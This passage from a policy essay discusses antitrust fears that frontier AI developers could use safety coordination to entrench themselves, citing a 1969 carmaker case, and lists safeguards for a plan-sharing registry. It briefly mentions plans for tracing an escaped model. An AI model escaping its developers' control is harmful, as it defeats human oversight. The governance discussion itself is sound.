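### The fear of protecting incumbents

Critics worry that the largest companies will use safety talks to protect their position. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The lead lawyer in *Buist* objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies that profit from them. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust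 laws* (2026).

This concern has a precedent. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The research was supposed to produce cleaner cars, but the government said the companies' cooperation had removed the pressure on any one of them to sell such cars first. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

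Established AI developers could agree on tests that only they can afford, or share warnings within a group that small companies cannot join. An agreement to improve at the same slower pace could also keep today's leaders ahead, although it might instead weaken them by giving companies outside the agreement more time to catch up. Plans for tracing an escaped model raise much less concern about competition, because they would keep a new company out of the market only if the group's members refused to help it.

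### Designing a safer exchange

An exchange could reduce these risks in several ways, though some would also make it less effective:

- **Write plans alone.** Each developer should finish and time-stamp its plan before seeing any competitor's. It would then have evidence that it chose its own triggers. It should also record its reasons for later changes, especially if they bring its plan closer to a competitor's.
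- **Use an intermediary.** Developers should send plans to the registry and receive only the parts they need. The registry's staff can point out a clash over preserving evidence, but should not ask one developer whether it would delay a release if another did.
- **Leave out commercial details.** Plans for competitors should not contain prices, customer names, release dates or spare computing capacity. The standard of evidence, which competitors need most, can usually do without all four.
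- **Publish what is safe to publish.** A public threshold is harder to portray as a secret signal, and customers can use it too.
- **Separate the people.** Security staff and lawyers can read competitors' plans, while people who set prices or schedule releases should not. This also matters for cloud companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to other AI developers and build models of their own, so a plan sent to their emergency staff should not reach their model teams.
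- **Keep decisions independent.** Each developer should remain free to depart from its plan without owing competitors a penalty. This makes the plan less credible, so any bond should go to a public authority and cover only steps such as notification or preserving evidence.
- **Admit newcomers.** The registry should offer membership on published terms and send urgent warnings to affected companies whether or not they belong.
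- **Begin with emergencies.** Developers can exchange plans for containing accidents while they seek a review letter or new law to cover decisions about delaying models. If they later want to pause together, they should get that legal protection before they discuss dates.
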